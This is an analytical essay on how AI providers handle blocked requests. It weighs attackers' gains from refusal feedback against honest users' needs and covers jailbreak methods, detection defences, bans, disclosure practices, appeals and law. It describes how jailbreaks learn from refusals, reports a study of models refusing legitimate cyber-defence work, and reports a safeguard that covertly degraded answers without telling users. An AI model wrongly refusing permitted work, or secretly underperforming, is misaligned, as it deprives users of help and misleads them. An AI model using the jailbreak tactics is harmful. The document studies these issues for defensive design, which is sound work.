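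Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, tested misleading replies against attackers who adapt, though on programs that recognise images. The attackers make tiny changes to a picture and watch the program's confidence scores, looking for a version that it mislabels. The defender can distort the scores without changing the label, so that they no longer reliably show whether the attacker is making progress.

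The table gives the share of 1,000 images that one classifier still labelled correctly after up to 2,500 queries per image. The last column shows the worst result among the four attack tactics Fu and colleagues tried.

| Defence | Standard attack | Most damaging attack tried |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Random noise added to the image | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| AAA-linear (earlier score distortion) | 79.9% | 17.5% |
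| AAA-sine (revised version) | 61.7% | 41.5% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 76.4% | 66.3% |

Of the defences, AAA-linear did best against the standard attack but worst against an attacker who adapted to it. It distorted scores in a regular pattern, which an attacker could exploit. The Dashed Line Defense breaks the relationship between real and reported scores into many small pieces, so a better attempt may produce either a higher or a lower score. Fu and colleagues describe this defence's worst result as an equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing tactics. The equilibrium holds only for the tactics they tested, and a new tactic could exploit their defence as they exploited AAA.

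Distorting scores is also a problem for anyone who needs them. It would do little harm to an app that only names the animal in a photo, but an employer who ranks candidates by how well their CVs match a job needs accurate scores.

This defence has no effect if attackers see only the label. Where nobody needs the scores, hiding them altogether is simpler and gives attackers much less information per reply.

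### Defences that learn from attacks

Operators can also change the system while the attacker is studying it, so that earlier replies become out of date. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) describes a defence in which a small language model rewrites every prompt before it reaches the main model. The rewriter is trained in advance to make harmful requests easier to recognise and harmless ones clearer. It keeps learning during use, updating after every five prompts. If the main model refuses a prompt, the rewriter treats that prompt as harmful and learns to rewrite similar ones so that they are more likely to be refused.

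The table shows average success rates for four attack methods on GPT-4o mini and five on the other two models. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged which attacks had succeeded.

| Model | No defence | Rewriting only | Rewriting and continued learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 43% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Llama 3 | 94% | 55% | 32% |

More than 60 percent of the improvement came from rewriting, which doesn't depend on detecting repeated attempts. Continued learning accounted for the rest, cutting attack success rates by a further 15 to 23 percentage points.

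An attacker who sends many similar prompts could make the rewriter overreact to one pattern. To prevent this, Kaneko and colleagues shrink any update that points in the same direction as recent ones. Without this precaution, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded about 11 percentage points more often.

The models scored slightly better on harmless prompts with the defence than without it. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a good human answer (lower is better), fell from 6.8 to 5.9 for GPT-4o mini and from 7.4 to 7.0 for Llama 3. But perplexity doesn't directly measure how often the system wrongly refuses people.

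Wrongful refusals are a particular worry because the defence learns from its own refusals. If the main model refuses a harmless question, the rewriter learns to make refusals of similar questions more likely. An attacker might provoke such refusals on purpose to make the service worse, much as the attackers in Gan and colleagues' model mislead a defender who learns from them. The defence also doesn't learn from the attacks it most needs to learn about, those that get through.

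In the experiment, about a third of the test requests were harmful. A real service would probably see a much smaller share, so the rewriter would have fewer attacks to learn from. Kaneko and colleagues also warn that constant updates need extra computing power and that the defence may not work against new kinds of attack.

### Spotting a series of queries

Stateful detection uses the same repetition as a warning sign, since an attacker who refines an image sends many similar versions of it.

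Honest users also send similar images, such as successive frames from a security camera, so similarity alone is not enough to identify an attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a system that groups similar images, then examines how the classifier's confidence changes over each group. The confidence tends to drift during an attack because each query depends on earlier answers, whereas it should vary without a trend in camera footage.

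They compared their system with Blacklight, an earlier detector that relies on similarity alone. These averages cover five attack methods.

| Image collection | Detector | Attack queries detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blacklight | 97% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10 | Two-stage system | 100% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Blacklight | 91% | 42% |
| ImageNet | Two-stage system | 100% | 6% |

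After tuning, Blacklight produced no false positives but detected only 67 and 54 percent of attack queries. The two-stage system identified an attack after an average of about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and about 45 on ImageNet. Many attacks of this kind take thousands of queries, so the operator would usually have time to act.

Lee and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of flagged queries that were harmless. This share would rise if attacks were rarer than in the test. For example, if one user in 1,000 is an attacker and a detector wrongly flags 6 percent of honest users, it flags about 60 honest users for every attacker it catches.

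The two-stage system can assess a group only if it contains at least 15 related queries. If an operator applied it to each account separately, someone could stay below that minimum by spreading 1,000 queries evenly across 72 accounts, with at most 14 from each.

Both detectors can close this gap by comparing queries across all accounts. But the two-stage system saves memory by discarding groups it hasn't updated recently, so an attacker might escape detection by waiting.

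It is also unclear how well these results carry over to language models. An attacker can ask for the same thing in completely different words, which makes prompts harder to group than slightly altered pictures.

### Query limits and bans

An attacker who can send unlimited queries can eventually succeed even if each reply reveals very little. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) defeated two deployed classifiers using one bit of information per query. Defeating each classifier took a few hundred dollars and over 600,000 queries, sent from accounts that were exempt from bans.

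An attacker using ordinary accounts would struggle to send that many queries. At 100 queries a day, one account would take more than 16 years to send 600,000. If the provider banned each account after 14 queries, the attacker would need about 43,000 accounts. Even at a dollar each, the accounts would cost far more than the queries.

He and colleagues therefore compare jailbreaks by the number of calls they make to the target. These calls are often scarcer than computing power because providers impose quotas, look for abuse and suspend accounts. The best method can depend on how many calls are allowed. With five calls per request to one Llama model, TAP, which uses the target's replies, succeeded 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 43.5 percent for random variations. With 100 calls, random variations succeeded 96 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for TAP.

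Across five models, random variations succeeded on 81 percent of requests within 100 calls. Only one of the seven methods that used a language model to write the attacks did better. An attacker with plenty of calls may therefore not need to learn much from refusals, in which case making refusals uniform would achieve little. Learning from each reply is more valuable when calls are scarce.

A made-up example shows how much bans can change this. Suppose an account costs $2 and a message costs one cent. An attacker who learns nothing from refusals succeeds on 2 percent of attempts, while informative refusals raise the success rate to 10 percent. The table shows the average cost of one success.

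| | No bans | Ban after five refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative refusals | $2.50 | $21 |
| Informative refusals | $2.10 | $5 |

Making refusals uninformative costs the attacker only an extra 40 cents without bans, but an extra $16 with them, because each wasted attempt then uses up part of an account. Bans raise C, the cost of a failed attack in Herley's model, so they can make uniform replies worthwhile where they would otherwise achieve little.

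Strict bans would also catch honest people. If a filter wrongly refuses one harmless message in 200, someone who sends 1,000 messages will get five wrongful refusals on average, enough for a ban under this rule. An operator could count only refusals within a short period, or only serious ones, but attackers would then get more attempts too. An attacker who is banned immediately can also tell which message triggered the ban, which is why some online games delay their bans.

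Limits and bans don't affect attackers who practise on their own copy of a model and send the target only the finished attack. The provider sees only a few queries and has to stop the attack based on their content alone.

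## What providers disclose about blocked requests

In laboratory tests, attackers usually needed fewer queries when a system's replies revealed more. Commercial providers still reveal quite a lot when they block a request, mainly because developers building products on their models need to find out what went wrong. The developer decides what to tell the product's users, but an attacker can often open a developer account too.

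### What each provider returns

The table shows what developers get back through each company's API, the interface that programs use to send requests to a model.

| Service | Date of description | What the developer learns from a block |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | November 2026 | A refusal code, usually with one of five categories and a short explanation |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | An error code for cybersecurity, or a delay and then no answer for biology |
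| Google's Gemini API | October 2026 | One of four error codes |
| Google Cloud | June 2026 | A reason code, and scores for four kinds of harm if the developer has turned the filters on |
| Microsoft Azure | May 2025 | A result for each kind of harm, and whether the filter detected a jailbreak |

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists refusal categories for cybersecurity, biology, building competing AI models, extracting the model's reasoning, and other harms. A typical explanation is "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." Some refusals fit no category and come with no explanation. Developers can have a refused request sent to another Claude model, and the response then identifies both models. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal written by the model itself arrives as ordinary text, so a developer can tell whether the model or a filter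 refused. Anthropic now discloses much more than it did in September 2025, when it told developers that a filter's refusal came with no message.

The error code described in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* shows that the problem is cybersecurity, but not which part of the request caused it. When a user's requests may break its rules, OpenAI sometimes holds back the answer while it runs more checks. Answers that pass arrive late, so a user who gets a full answer may still be able to tell that the request looked suspicious.

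OpenAI's apps tell users when an extra check is running. In June 2026, OpenAI's help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explained that either the content of a request or a high volume of recent risky requests from the same account could trigger a check. By the end of July, the page no longer included this explanation. The explanation would have helped an attacker decide whether to reword a request or switch accounts, though OpenAI may have removed it only to shorten the page.

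Sometimes the provider has a weaker model answer a request instead of blocking it. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI's coding tool Codex did this with suspicious requests. Users could see the switch from a notice in the app and the model's name in the logs.

The four codes in Google's *Safety settings* stand for a general safety block, a jailbreak attempt, prohibited content and a blocklist match. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes much more detailed feedback for cloud customers. The filters score the model's response for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content, and give separate scores for how likely and how severe the harm is. Google says it rounds these scores to one decimal place, but its example shows eight decimal places.

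Microsoft rates each kind of harm on four levels of severity, and its optional jailbreak detector returns only a yes or no. When a filter blocks a request, Microsoft tells the developer which category triggered the block.

### Which details help attackers

A request to Anthropic's API has seven possible outcomes: an answer, a refusal in one of five categories, or a refusal with no category. Each outcome can therefore reveal at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits, compared with one bit if the API showed only whether it had refused.

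Disclosing the category of a blocked request probably helps honest users more than attackers. Someone who asks for malware already knows that the request is about cybersecurity, but a programmer whose backup script resembles malware may not. Scores are more useful than categories to an attacker who is refining a request.

Google's filters are off by default and developers choose the thresholds, so attackers have no reason to defeat a filter on their own account when they could switch it off. This may make Google's scores less dangerous than they look, but attackers could still use them for practice, then send the finished request to a business that has the same filter turned on.

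Anthropic also charges for refused requests about biology, competing AI models and extracting the model's reasoning, even if the model produced no output. It does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. In Herley's terms, the charge raises C, the cost of a failed attack. If each refusal cost one cent, an attacker who received 600,000 refusals would pay $6,000.

Anthropic doesn't charge for cybersecurity refusals that arrive before any output. It says it charges for refusals in the categories where it measured few false positives as of September 2026. This seems sensible, because charging for every refusal would also make honest customers pay for the filter's mistakes.

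### The safeguard that Anthropic hid

Providers seldom explain why they reveal or hide the reasons for a block. Anthropic explained its choice in June 2026, after it released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard for requests about developing cutting-edge AI models. When the system detected such a request, it deliberately gave less effective help without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

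Anthropic had disclosed the policy in a 319-page document about the model, and many researchers were furious when they found it. They now knew that some answers might be deliberately worse, but couldn't tell which. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that the policy also conflicted with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which says the model should be open about any ways it isn't helping.

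Anthropic apologized within about a day and said it would make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for hiding it: "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". A hidden filter could be narrower, affecting fewer honest users, and Anthropic could release it sooner.

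This argument makes some sense, because attackers who can see exactly where a filter starts blocking can look for requests just outside that boundary. The operator then has to block a wider range of requests, including more requests from legitimate users. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new filters.

But the visible version of this safeguard doesn't seem to have required many false positives for long. By September, requests about competing AI models were among the categories where Anthropic measured low volumes of false positives. That could partly be because few people make such requests, so the rate of false positives may not be low. Still, the low volume suggests that hiding the safeguard mainly saved Anthropic some time.

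### What refusals cost honest users

The best argument for telling users why a request was blocked is that filters make mistakes, and the people affected have to work around them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests, all of which were legitimate.

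The refusal rate was 19.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2 percent for GPT-4o and 6.6 percent for Llama 3.3. The models refused 43.8 percent of requests for help making systems harder to attack and 34.3 percent of those about analysing malware, but none of those about reading logs. They refused 30.5 percent of requests with words like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of other requests.

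A student who gets a refusal without a reason might reasonably reply that they are on the defending team. But the models refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned authorization, compared with 11.6 percent of those that didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too.

Students may have mentioned authorization more often when asking for something that sounded dangerous, so this comparison doesn't show that mentioning it caused the refusals. In a more informative test, the researchers removed the mentions of authorization from refused requests, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. But if they retried only the refused requests, some might have succeeded even with the same wording.

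The samples are also small. Judging from the published percentages, only about 130 requests mentioned authorization. Campbell and colleagues highlight a 50 percent refusal rate for requests that mentioned authorization and also contained a suspicious word, but there seem to have been only about ten of these.

The study also doesn't test whether giving reasons would help. It counts as refusals both answers that explained why the model wouldn't help and vague answers that avoided useful detail. The models date from 2024, so current refusal rates may be very different. The study does show that honest users run into refusals often enough to need a way around them, and that an obvious way to fix a request may make things worse.

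The reason given for a block doesn't have to be very detailed to be useful. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, about a feature of a version-control program in April. The error message identified cybersecurity as the problem and linked to a form for requesting an adjustment. Honest users can learn from such a message whom to ask, while an attacker probably learns very little.

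Even when an error names a specific category, developers may not be able to tell what triggered it. In May 2025, a developer's program sent an Azure model a question in Polish about credit risk at banks. According to the forum post *Avoiding jailbreak flag at a Generation flag in RAG*, the error reported a jailbreak attempt and advised changing the prompt. The program combined users' questions with text from stored documents, so the trigger could have been in the question, the documents or the developer's instructions. Highlighting the suspicious passage would have made the problem much easier to fix, but it would also have shown an attacker what to reword.

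Reasons for a refusal are especially useful to software that can't ask for help. Campbell and colleagues worry that an AI agent defending a network might fail silently after a refusal and leave the system exposed. With a refusal code, the developer can program the agent to try another model or alert a person. An attacker's program can use the same code to decide when to try again, but it could usually recognize a refusal from the text anyway.

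### Warnings, bans and appeals

Bans affect people far more than single refusals do, so there is more reason to explain them. As of November 2026, OpenAI first sends an error and a warning email to an organization that repeatedly makes high-risk requests. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access to the model. Developers can avoid this by labelling each request with a code for the user who sent it, so that OpenAI can block only that user. But OpenAI says it can't currently unblock individual users, so a mistaken block is a serious problem for the person affected.

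Anthropic also sends warnings, and lists general grounds for bans, such as repeated policy violations or opening an account from an unsupported country. Banned users can log in to fill out an appeal form. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives figures for the first half of 2026, and an earlier Anthropic report covers the six months before. (The last two rows are calculated from the others.)

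| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3% | 11% |

Successful appeals rose 25-fold, while bans rose about eightfold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or become better at correcting them. The figures don't show what share of all bans were mistaken, because about 96 percent of banned users didn't appeal. Many of them may have known they had broken the rules, or may have had plenty of other accounts. Others may have been honest users who didn't think an appeal would work.

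Users find it harder to appeal when they don't know what they did wrong. The forum post *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* describes a software developer's appeal against a warning from OpenAI. In its reply, OpenAI didn't identify the prompt or policy behind the warning, or anything to avoid in future. The developer was building ordinary features such as logins and backups, and no longer knew how to use Codex safely.

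### Legal duties to give reasons

EU law requires providers to explain some decisions, but mostly bans and content removals. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. They must give a clear and specific statement of reasons when they remove or hide a user's content, or close an account, because they consider the content illegal or against their terms. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, the legal or contractual grounds, any use of automation, and how to challenge the decision. The duty applies only if the provider has the user's electronic contact details.

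Article 17 exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so a spammer has no right to learn which message got them caught. It has no similar exemption for people who probe a system for weaknesses. But a statement of reasons only has to be as precise as is reasonably possible in the circumstances, which may let a provider leave out details of how its filters work.

Anthropic says that some features of Claude.ai fall under the Act. Article 17 applies most clearly when a provider takes down something a user has stored or shared, or closes an account for a hosting service. It probably doesn't cover an ordinary refusal, because the provider hasn't removed anything the user posted. But legislators wrote the Act before chatbots became popular, and a court might interpret it more broadly.

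The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. People subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a credit-scoring case that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually used. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must let a regulator or court weigh them against the person's rights.

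A single refused prompt is unlikely to be significant enough for this rule to apply, but an automated ban might be if someone depends on the account for work. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied these rules to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud.

The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation, but it covers decisions based on high-risk AI systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and the duty falls on the organization that uses the system. An employer who rejects a candidate because of a model's score might therefore have to explain the decision to the candidate, but the model's provider wouldn't have to explain why it refused a prompt.

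The United States has no general federal law requiring companies to explain automated decisions. Lenders must give specific reasons for rejecting an application, and a 2021 Texas law requires the largest social media platforms to explain why they removed a post. From 2027, businesses must follow California's rules on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. The rules let a business withhold information that would weaken its security or fraud defences. None of these laws and rules seems to cover an AI provider's ordinary refusals.

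Misleading replies may carry more legal risk than refusals. US law bans deceptive business practices, and a customer who paid for a model's best work but secretly got something worse would have a stronger complaint than one who got a refusal. Anthropic's disclosure of its hidden safeguard might have helped the company against such a complaint, although the disclosure was in a 319-page document that few customers would read.

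### Giving different people different reasons

Providers could explain more about blocked requests to people they trust. Anthropic and OpenAI already verify some customers, but they use verification mainly to decide what to block. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels of access for security work. Individuals applying for the lowest level must show a government ID, while organizations applying for the highest undergo a detailed review in collaboration with the US government. OpenAI has a similar program called Trusted Access.

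Verified customers also have more ways to correct mistakes. In an email to a customer in September, Anthropic (2026) said that people in its program can report a suspected false positive and have staff review the block. Anthropic didn't promise to tell them what had triggered the filter.

Giving these customers full reasons looks fairly safe, because a verified identity is expensive to lose. In the earlier made-up example of bans after five refusals, an attacker with $2 accounts paid about $21 per success when refusals were uninformative. If only verified customers received informative refusals, and a verified account cost $200, each success using verified accounts would cost about $490. The attacker would do better to stay anonymous unless a verified account cost less than about $9.

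This assumes that attackers have to get verified themselves. Someone who steals a verified customer's access key would get the fuller reasons and the looser filters. Anthropic seems worried about stolen keys, since it requires customers in the program to replace their keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, it will stop allowing long-lived keys even at the lowest level.

Delaying the explanation for a refusal could hinder attackers in the same way that delayed bans hinder cheaters in online games. But a student defending a network during a competition can't wait a week to find out why a model refused. Delays suit warnings and bans better, where the user can still benefit from an explanation later.

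In its cybersecurity checks, OpenAI watches most organizations for suspicious activity and limits their access once that activity passes a threshold, so the sender may not know which request was responsible. For customers whose data it has agreed not to keep, OpenAI also blocks individual requests, presumably because it can't go back and examine earlier ones. These customers get more privacy, but any attackers among them also get faster feedback on each attempt.

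Giving reasons only on appeal would make attackers spend time getting each explanation, although a language model could write their appeals. Reviewing the appeals would also be expensive for the provider. If each of Anthropic's 398,000 appeals took ten minutes to review, the work would have occupied more than 60 full-time staff for six months. Those appeals were only about bans, and refusals are probably far more common.

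None of the providers' documents reports a test of giving verified customers fuller reasons for a block, delaying the reasons, or giving them on appeal. To test fuller reasons, a provider could show a random half of its verified customers the passage that triggered each block, and compare how quickly the two halves finished their work. It could also hire people to attack both versions, and compare how many attempts they needed with and without seeing the passage.
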